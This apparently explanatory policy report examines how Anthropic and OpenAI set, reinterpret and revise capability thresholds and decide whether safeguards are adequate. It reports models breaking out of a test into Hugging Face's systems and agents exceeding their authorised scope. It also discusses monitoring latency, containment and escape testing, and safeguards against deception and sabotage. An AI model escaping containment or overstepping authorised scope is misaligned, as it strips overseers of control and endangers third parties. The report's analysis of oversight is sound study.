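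Anthropic did not name the trial, but it may have been the one that Hong and colleagues published that month, which randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. About 5.2% of those with AI (about four people) completed the work, against 6.6% of those without (about five). An optimist can point out that AI gave no visible advantage, but a pessimist can reply that so few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out AI doubling a novice's chances, and that newer models may help more.

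Anthropic's decision in May 2025 therefore depended only partly on the evidence. The tests showed that it could not rule out the danger, and the rule it had chosen in 2024 required new safeguards in that case. Someone less worried about AI might have chosen a rule that required proof of danger, and would then have released Opus 4 without them. Cost was not a serious obstacle, because Anthropic found that it could introduce the ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable expense.

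OpenAI made the same choice with GPT-5, which it treated as "High" in biology even though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold. Gemini may have been less capable in biology, or Google DeepMind may have wanted more proof. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the companies don't use the same test.

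### When a threshold is expensive to cross

The next set of thresholds would have required much more of Anthropic. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. For the most dangerous capabilities, people generally took this to include protecting the model's weights against state-backed attackers.

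Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie primer, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy. He saw no plausible way to achieve that level of protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it about as much. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years.

He said this distorted Anthropic's assessment of risk. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, and he thought it would do the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to declare that the models lacked the capabilities, or that the safeguards would be strong enough in time. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions, but he wished it were not in that position.

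His description of the pressure is credible because it doesn't flatter his employer. His assurance about the results is weaker evidence, because he works for the company and the account supports a change he wanted. "No unreasonable calls" is also an easy standard to meet when the evidence allows either verdict, since commercial pressure could push every close decision the same way without making any single one unreasonable.

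Karnofsky's answer was to reduce the consequences of an unwelcome verdict, and the rewrite dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally. He expected this to make it easier for the company to be honest about its risks. Someone who trusts AI companies less could conclude from the same account that the consequences should stay and somebody else should make the decision. Anthropic partly agrees, at least for the long run. It recommends in its policy that third parties determine which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

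In the five months after February 2026, Anthropic reworded its two most important capability thresholds. If it had been reluctant to declare thresholds crossed because it feared the consequences, it might instead have become more willing to do so during that time.

### The threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic's second biological threshold concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Until May 2026, a model crossed this threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make and use weapons that might do far more damage than Covid-19.

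Anthropic itself pointed out the problem with this wording in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. A system card is a report on a model's capabilities and risks that developers publish when they release the model. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that if the threshold was taken "at face value", Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help to people working on such weapons. Anthropic still judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because such a literal reading did not match the risks its policy addressed. It added that it would probably revise the wording.

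Tests of Mythos Preview that month had mixed results. The model outperformed three-quarters of the human participants on a task that involved predicting and designing biological sequences. Anthropic treated this as an early sign of the dangerous capability, necessary for it but not sufficient. In a separate trial, people made plans with the model's help, but no plan was both much improved by that help and likely to succeed. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold either.

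Under the revised wording, which took effect on May 26, a model must "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic specifies a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes. The model crosses the threshold if it lets this team design and deploy a weapon that, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, would require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

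In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, published two weeks later, Anthropic judged that the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors without safeguards, but that it had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold. These judgments would have been hard to reconcile under the earlier wording, unless the weapons in question fell short of the required scale. They are consistent under the new wording, because a model can greatly help an expert team without replacing the specialist the team lacks.

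A pessimist has good reason to object. Anthropic made a public promise in ordinary words, then decided the words didn't mean what they appeared to mean, and changed them once its models seemed to meet them. The new test also misses some real dangers, because a model could make an attack much more likely without substituting for anyone. It could halve the time a capable team needs, or help the team avoid a few mistakes that would make the attack fail.

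Anthropic's defence is also reasonable. If many existing models already met the old threshold, it no longer distinguished the models that needed further safeguards. The new wording is more specific, and because it makes a fixed comparison with 2023, a model can still meet the threshold even if earlier models were nearly as helpful. The change also made one part of the threshold easier to meet, since it now requires damage comparable to that of Covid-19 rather than far beyond it.

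Commercial cost explains this decision less well than it would have a year earlier. After the rewrite, if a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic planned to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, study the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on them. It recommends much tougher measures for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt them alone. Still, announcing that a model could help create new weapons might have alarmed customers and governments.

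Prior views of risk probably mattered more than test results, which can show how much a model helps a team but not whether that kind of help is the one to worry about. To reject the literal reading of the threshold, Anthropic had to decide which danger the threshold was meant to address, and it chose the danger that a model could make up for the scarcity of top specialists.

### The threshold for AI research

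Anthropic has changed its AI-research threshold more often than its biological ones. The danger in AI research is that AI could speed up its own development faster than people can assess the risks. Such acceleration is much harder to define than help with a particular weapon.

| Date | What a model had to do to cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Significantly advance AI development |
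| March 2025 | Lower level: fully automate entry-level AI research. Upper level: dramatically speed up the growth of effective computing power |
| February 2026 | Compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Double the pace of progress in AI capabilities, compared with the pace expected without much help from AI |
| July 2026 | Double it compared with that pace and also with the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much |

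On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level of the March 2025 threshold. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that confidently ruling out that the model had reached this level was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic had treated Opus 4 differently in biology, where doubt was enough to bring in the safeguards. But it did take a precaution with Opus 4.6. It had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 the same day. Crossing the lower level would have obliged Anthropic to identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. That would have added little to what it was already doing, so it is hard to explain the verdict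 as a way to avoid extra work. Two weeks later the rewritten policy replaced both levels.

The February version of Anthropic's new threshold could have meant either that AI doubled the pace of progress or that it doubled researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress. Doubling productivity is much easier, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power, and twice the research effort may not produce twice the progress.

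The July change dealt with the harder question of whether AI's help counts when it only offsets a slowdown in other progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI capabilities have been improving by 15 points a year on some index. Progress from human work and bigger computers then slows to 7 points a year, but help from AI brings the total back to 15. AI has more than doubled what the pace would otherwise be, so the model appears to have crossed the threshold under the April wording. Under the July wording it hasn't, because progress is no faster than before.

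Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may well stay steady rather than accelerate. That reason is coherent, and Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to define. The July version also made a smaller change in the same direction. The April version required only that the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, but the July version requires that this seem likely.

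A pessimist might reply that AI doing most of the research is dangerous at any speed, because people would then depend on it to build and test its successors. Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI systems that could sabotage important work, which partly addresses this worry. But some duties depend on the AI-research threshold alone. A model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report from which it has removed important information. If Anthropic also has a clear lead over its competitors, it must delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. By narrowing the threshold's definition, Anthropic made these duties less likely to apply soon. Commercial pressure is therefore a more plausible influence here than in the Opus 4.6 decision, though nothing in Anthropic's explanation shows that it played a part.

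In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. It also found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The two findings are compatible because the threshold is based on how fast AI capabilities improve, not on how much of the work AI does. Someone who cared more about human control might have based the threshold on AI's share of the work, and would find the 26% alarming.

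The pace of progress is open to interpretation. Anterola and colleagues took scores for Anthropic's models from a chart in the Mythos Preview system card, which combines many tests into one index. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose by about 16 points a year. Between Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, it rose at a rate of about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times as fast. They concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the fivefold increase they propose as a common threshold, although its increase was well above Anthropic's threshold of a doubling.

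The result depends heavily on the starting date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 138, and Mythos Preview scored 161 about thirteen months later. That is a gain of roughly 21 points a year, only 1.3 times the earlier pace. Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' progress in one year, which favours measuring over the longer period. However, its threshold also covers a doubling that the company expects but has not yet observed, provided that AI is plausibly the main cause. Someone who already expects AI to accelerate its own development could therefore treat the jump in early 2026 as the start of a trend, while a sceptic could wait for several more models before deciding.

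## How do AI developers decide that their safeguards are good enough?

Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 once the company could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help a novice make a weapon. Someone then had to decide whether the safeguards Anthropic had built were strong enough. A developer can check its safeguards against a named standard, argue that the residual risk is acceptable, or argue that its model adds little to the risk that competitors already create. The same safeguards can pass one of these tests and fail another.

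### Three tests that can disagree

The most influential named standards come from RAND, a research organisation, and grade the security of model weights by the attackers it should stop. As Painter explains in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, the lower levels match ordinary commercial practice, and Security Level 3 (SL3) should deter hacking groups without state backing. SL4 is meant to stop states, and SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable institutions.

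An outside expert could check whether a company has reached SL3 without any opinion on how likely a catastrophe is. But the company still has to decide which capabilities call for SL3 and which for SL4, and that decision depends on how dangerous it thinks those capabilities are. A high standard can also be very expensive to meet. Someone told Painter that a start-up with 30 staff might have to take all of them off research to meet the security requirements.

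A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a model's residual risk is acceptable. In early 2025, according to Painter, developers mostly relied on "inability arguments", which are arguments that a model is safe because it can't do the harmful thing. He expected these to become harder to make as models passed more capability tests, so developers would have to base their arguments on monitoring, internal controls and alignment instead.

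A safety case can cover anything relevant, including how safeguards work together, but people can still disagree about how convincing it has to be. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, approved of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

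In a marginal-risk comparison, the developer estimates how much danger its model adds, given that other companies' models already exist. The escape clauses in several frameworks are based on this comparison. In the version Painter describes, a developer may continue past its own limits if it thinks holding back would do more harm than going ahead. It must then tell the authorities that the overall risk is intolerable and press for government action.

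Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe how Anthropic broadened its escape clause. The 2023 policy reserved it for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also covered any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. According to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025 that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

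In the earlier invented example, these tests can give different results. At capability level 3, the safeguards removed 80% of the risk, enough to pass a standard requiring 80%. They failed the pessimist's safety case because the residual loss was $4 billion and holding the model back would cost only $2 billion. But that calculation assumed that a delay would prevent the whole $4 billion loss. If rivals would create more than half of that risk anyway, a delay saves less than $2 billion, and the pessimist should agree to deploy while remaining just as worried about AI.

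Developers can easily abuse this comparison. If rivals' models are similar enough to cause the same harm, they probably also offer customers most of the same benefits, so the public would lose less than $2 billion from a delay, though the developer would still lose its sales. A company that counts its rivals when it estimates harm, but not when it estimates benefits, will deploy too readily. In a close race, every developer can make the same argument about the others.

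### Did ASL-3 security have to stop Anthropic's own staff?

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards included a security standard for the model's weights, and people at the company had different ideas of what it required. According to Karnofsky, some believed that even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, while others believed that the company wasn't trying to stop sophisticated insiders.

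Until May 14, 2025, Anthropic's security standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the company's log of changes. That wording favoured the stricter reading, in which the standard covered a skilled employee acting alone. Version 2.2 of the policy then amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, along with any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. About a week later, it released Opus 4 and published *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes how it put the safeguards in place.

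Critics objected that a company shouldn't weaken a standard just before it has to meet it. They suspected that Anthropic hadn't met the old standard when its policy required it to, although temporary measures might have kept it compliant. They also thought the exclusion could be large, because it seemed to cover anyone with access to systems that process the weights, possibly a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its insiders may not be able to stop outsiders either.

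ASL-3 was meant to address the danger of amateurs getting help with weapons, and Anthropic argued that theft plays little part in that danger. Critics replied that someone other than an amateur might steal the model because it was valuable, and that it could then spread widely. ASL-3 security would also have to be adequate until a model reached the next threshold. By then the model might be accelerating AI research, which would give a state a strong reason to steal it.

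Neither side claimed that the safeguards would stop a skilled insider. The two sides disagreed more about how dangerous the model would be once stolen than about how well the safeguards worked.

Karnofsky thought the stricter goal was unrealistic in the time available. But he described the looser one as achievable and not very ambitious, and thought Anthropic would probably have met it even without limiting how fast data can leave its systems, which had taken a lot of effort. If so, Anthropic could have met the reworded standard with less work.

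Outsiders also found it hard to judge how long ASL-3 would have to be enough, because they didn't know how Anthropic would define the next level. In 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the May 2025 policy still had no public definition of ASL-4. Anthropic later explained that it had left the higher levels largely undefined on purpose, hoping to define them once it knew more about the capabilities involved.

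### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved several safeguards from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry.

| Safeguard | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 filters, access limits and security | Required | Anthropic still promises them, whatever rivals do |
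| Protection of the weights against states (SL4) | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| An argument that the risks from automated AI research are acceptable | Required | Recommended for the whole industry, at a higher threshold |
| A pause if safeguards fall short | Implied, with an escape clause | Not promised, unless Anthropic has a clear lead |

Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), point out that this reverses Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it is clearly ahead. It also promises to make a serious effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. The comparison with competitors,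 which used to be an exception in a footnote, now determines most of what Anthropic must do beyond ASL-3.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The evidence of danger was too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, the US government had become less interested in AI safety, and one company would struggle to provide the strongest safeguards alone. To illustrate the third reason, it cited RAND's statement that SL5 is "currently not possible". That statement is weaker support than it looks, because Anthropic moved SL4, not SL5, into its recommendations. Karnofsky's point about how long it would take to protect model weights against states is stronger support.

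Karnofsky thought some competitors were close enough behind to treat a pause by one company as an opportunity. Because the evidence was so ambiguous, he expected the pausing company to look deluded and its rivals to find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thought a company that is winning a race is better placed to propose that everyone slow down. He could imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, and had a private document about them, but he didn't trust anyone to define them well enough in advance for a binding commitment.

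He also argued from experience that Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks improved a great deal under ASL-3 because many busy teams shared a public target that turned out to be achievable. The ASL-4 targets, he said, were so distant that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work or continue with ordinary improvements. Version 3.0 therefore introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding goals meant to be "ambitious but achievable". It also requires a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic assesses the overall risk from its models and explains why it is going ahead.

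This may well be a better way to motivate a company, but it changes what counts as good enough. Anthropic used to ask which safeguards would make the risk low, and now it also asks which ones its staff can deliver. Karnofsky accepts that the two approaches are incompatible as ways of setting goals. A team could meet every goal on an achievable roadmap while the residual risk keeps rising, because models may improve faster than safeguards. The Risk Reports are supposed to show this, but they don't require the company to stop.

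Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, disliked the change at first but later changed their minds. They thought it was better for Anthropic to withdraw its promise honestly than to keep it and fall behind, or to keep it and use the escape clause, which would have rewarded the company for arguing that its marginal risk was small. The loss of the pause commitment also troubled them less than it did other people because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

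They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They thought a pause would have credibly signaled that the company was worried, and doubted that a report admitting to high risk would cause the same reaction. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the reports. In their view, Anthropic could have promised more of the inexpensive measures it could take alone, such as a minimum level of safety staffing. If the real problem is that companies can't act alone, they thought Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

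They also noted that Anthropic would mostly be judging itself. The company has since partly addressed this. In April, according to Anthropic, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

Other critics accused Anthropic of breaking its promises. Employees had talked about the thresholds as firm limits, and some outsiders had supported the company partly for that reason. Karnofsky replied that the policy had always allowed revisions and contained an escape clause, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was obliged to pause.

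The critics seem right that Anthropic went beyond the exception it already had. The old exception applied when a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic can cross the threshold first. Several of the critics still thought it was better to withdraw the promise openly than to break it when it became inconvenient, and some of them thought the new policy was an improvement.

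Most of this dispute is about what restraint by one company achieves. Karnofsky takes catastrophic risk seriously, but thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would probably do little to reduce it and might make things worse. The critics think the promise was valuable even if Anthropic never had to keep it, because companies and governments find it easier to agree on limits when they can trust each other's commitments. In terms of the invented example, Karnofsky thinks rivals would create most of the residual risk even if Anthropic paused. A pessimist who thought a pause would persuade others to slow down would put the rivals' share much lower.

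### Which safeguards did GPT-5.3-Codex need?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, though the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that the framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model at this level, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). These safeguards are supposed to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

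OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had seen no sign of that autonomy in its tests, and its internal experts agreed.

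The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on measures of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the text ambiguous. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

OpenAI handled doubt differently in the two halves of this decision. It wasn't sure that the model was "High" in cybersecurity, so it applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but there it relied on indirect tests and left out the extra safeguards. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, the model would have needed the extra safeguards even on OpenAI's own reading of the text.

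The two sides disagreed partly about what a sentence meant. They also disagreed about how dangerous the model was, because they had different views of how far it could act alone. They did not get to the question of whether the safeguards worked.

The case mattered because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets its legal duties, and described its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. It is unclear whether courts will treat only these documents as the frameworks that the law enforces, but if they do, a similar complaint could become harder to bring.

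### What OpenAI did when a model reached "Critical"

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that it had made them less likely to refuse cyber requests. Fortune (2026) asked outside experts whether the incident meant OpenAI had already passed "Critical", the highest level in its framework. A lawyer at Encode thought the unreleased model appeared to have passed it, and the founder of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of the framework supported this.

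OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two ways a model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. A single break-in, such as the one at Hugging Face, doesn't establish that a model could attack many critical systems. Whether that break-in meets the second definition depends on how well defended Hugging Face was and how new the attack was, so people could agree on what happened and still disagree about the level.

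On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the July incident. It did not announce that the models involved in that incident were Critical, and it said GPT-5.6 Sol was only "High".

According to Fortune (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing model development once a model reached Critical, while it worked out further safeguards. OpenAI's response was narrower. On August 7 it paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. On August 18, it added in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some Astra training and testing met the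 new requirements and could go ahead, but a significant number of other jobs stayed paused.

OpenAI could argue that a pause is meant to gain time to build safeguards, so work that already has them need not stay paused. It had also said in August only that Astra might be Critical. But OpenAI designed the new controls itself and decided which work met them, while also revising the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the framework dated back to 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. OpenAI was revising its rule just as it became demanding, as Anthropic had done with its security standard in 2025.

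On September 1 OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level, the top of its scale, and two days later it began releasing the model. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI therefore judged that restricted access, monitoring and isolation were enough for a model at that level. Its August statements relied on the strength of these safeguards and did not use the clause about rivals.

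By this point the company and its critics agreed that the model was very dangerous, and they disagreed mainly about how well the safeguards worked. One example is OpenAI's new monitoring system. Before July, OpenAI had not monitored every training run or test in which a model used tools. Now automated detectors continuously check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. In the most serious cases, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't.

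A model could keep going for up to an hour after OpenAI's monitoring system first detects a problem. That limit will reassure someone who thinks a model would need days to do serious damage, but not someone who expects it to break out and copy itself within minutes. The monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. An optimist could reasonably question whether that is worthwhile for every run, although OpenAI decided that it was.

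### From a fixed rule to a safety case

In the autumn, OpenAI again suspended work on its most capable models after further incidents in which agents went beyond what it had authorised, despite its new safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to press reports, had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

By November OpenAI had changed how it decides what is safe enough. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. The company has introduced safety cases and wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape the systems that contain them.

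OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident showed that it should not rely on isolation alone. The company now relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, and more on alignment once a model has wider access. This explains how a developer could be comfortable testing GPT-6.1 Astra but unwilling to release it. Keeping a model off the internet limits the harm it can do if it ignores its instructions, but a released model needs access to other systems to be useful.

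A safety case works better than a single rule for everything at the Critical level, because the danger depends on what the model can access as well as what it can do. But it also gives OpenAI more discretion. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Outsiders could tell whether OpenAI had paused development at Critical, as the old framework required, but they will find it much harder to judge whether a safety case should have convinced the company.

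The pauses also bear on Karnofsky's prediction that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like these. OpenAI did slow down, and this hurt it competitively, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. Karnofsky could answer that the pauses were short, or that the incidents did more than the framework to cause them. OpenAI attributed the August pause to both the July incident and the evidence about Astra.

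It is harder to tell whether one company's restraint encouraged any other's. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, even though it no longer had a general commitment to pause. But it said it made the decision independently of any safety incidents, and nothing in the report suggests it was following OpenAI's example.

OpenAI has since complained, much as Anthropic did, that it has to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. On December 1, InfoCom reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, had proposed shared limits on AI capabilities. A company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass one of these limits, so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage.

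For the first limit, OpenAI wants the proof to focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Its proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

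## Can thresholds be set by a method that both sides accept?

An optimist and a pessimist who can't agree on a threshold might still agree on a way of choosing one. People settle smaller disputes this way when they toss a coin, which works because nobody knows the result in advance. Methods for setting thresholds are harder to agree on because most of them depend on an estimate of the danger, so both sides can often predict which threshold a method will produce.

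### Working back from a tolerable risk

Regulators in other industries often start by deciding how much risk is acceptable. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For each plant, the UK's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

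*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) adapts this approach to AI. A company or regulator first sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. It then builds a risk model, which maps the paths from a capability to the harm, and uses it to set the capability threshold at the level where the risk would exceed the limit. The model also helps identify safeguards that would bring the risk back under the limit.

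Setting the limit first makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It also makes vague promises easier to check. One critic complained in 2023 that Anthropic, in its first policy, called some dangers "unlikely" without specifying whether this meant one in ten or one in a thousand.

The two sides would still have to choose a limit, and other industries give them little guidance. In *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared Anthropic's first policy with UK government guidance. According to the paper, existing limits on the frequency of events that kill at least 1,000 people range from 10^-4 to 10^-10 a year, a millionfold difference. IAPS thought Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed more risk than these limits do.

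Limits also depend on what society gets in return for the risk. Maritime regulators worked out how much benefit justifies a death by borrowing a ratio from aviation and measuring benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

Suppose the two sides nevertheless agree on a limit of 10^-4 catastrophes a year from biological attacks that a model makes possible. The extra risk from the model is the number of attempts a year multiplied by the rise in each attempt's chance of success. (This assumes that the model doesn't change the number of attempts.)

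| Expected attempts | Attempts per year | Tolerable rise in the chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 1 | 10^-4, or one in 10,000 |
| One a century | 0.01 | 10^-2, or one in 100 |

Someone who expects an attempt every year will therefore want a threshold a hundred times stricter than someone who expects one every century, even though both accept the same limit. If the added chance of success grows tenfold with each capability level, their thresholds will be two levels apart. In the earlier invented example, the optimist and the pessimist were only one level apart.

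The record of past attacks won't settle the dispute over biological thresholds. Anterola and colleagues point out that records of cyberattacks can correct a bad estimate of cyber risk, but that there have been effectively no successful, sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. An optimist can take this as evidence that attempts are very rare, while a pessimist can reply that few people try because such attacks are so difficult, and that more would try if a model could help them.

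The calculation also needs a baseline. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring the risk that AI adds in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise means many more deaths when the cause of death is common, like heart attacks, than when it is rare, like shark attacks. But they leave open whether the baseline should include existing AI models, and whether a developer should count only its competitors' models or its own as well. The choice of time span also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months would miss the harm from a weapon that takes several years to build.

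A company that must stay under a risk limit has a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to divide an attack into stages, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, and have separate assessors estimate each one. This makes it harder for any one assessor to influence the overall estimate, but because the stage estimates are multiplied together, small differences at each stage can become large overall. If optimistic assessors gave half the pessimists' figure at each of five stages, the two groups' overall estimates would differ by a factor of 32.

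Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform capability thresholds but not determine them, because the estimates are so unreliable. A company might keep a threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, because the capability is very beneficial or because it has good reason to distrust the estimates. This is sensible given the evidence, but someone still has to decide when to follow the risk limit.

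### Choosing tripwires that a hard test can check

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, tried to explain what makes a good tripwire, since companies had published theirs with little explanation of how they chose them. He proposed five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for the capability to harm society beyond the risks it already faces.
- The safeguards are difficult enough to need preparation. (If they are cheap and quick, developers can introduce them as soon as the risk seems at all plausible.)
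- Without the safeguards, the potential damage is very high.
- The description is clear enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

For the damage criterion, Karnofsky looked for a "nontrivial likelihood" of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a "substantial likelihood" of one costing more than $10 billion. For comparison, the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost an estimated $10 billion, and Covid-19 cost trillions.

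These criteria can rule out some candidates without much argument. For example, AI might help criminals commit large-scale fraud, but banks would probably improve their defences before the losses became catastrophic. Karnofsky's final list has six tripwires, covering chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and AI research. He thought the case for the cyber tripwires was probably weaker than the case for some of the others.

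The criteria work less well when people disagree about probabilities. At level 2 in the invented example, the pessimist thinks an unsafeguarded model has a one in 500 chance of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe, and the optimist thinks the chance is one in 5,000. They could reasonably disagree about whether that risk is trivial. The last criterion also brings back the question of timing, since someone who expects a capability to arrive in 2060 could leave it off the list.

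Karnofsky accepted that judgement calls about likelihood and risk tolerance would play a large role, and he offered his figures as examples for others to adjust. He also disclosed his marriage to Anthropic's president, which might make some people reluctant to treat his list as neutral.

His more useful idea for settling disputes is the "limit eval", the hardest test of a capability that a developer could in principle run within a year or so. For basic biological weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through an entire harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. For cyberattacks, experts like those in a mid-level state programme might use the model to attack consenting organisations in ways that only the best programmes have managed.

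Nuclear weapons research provides a precedent. In the Nth Country Experiment, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information. The laboratory wanted to know how easily other countries could do the same.

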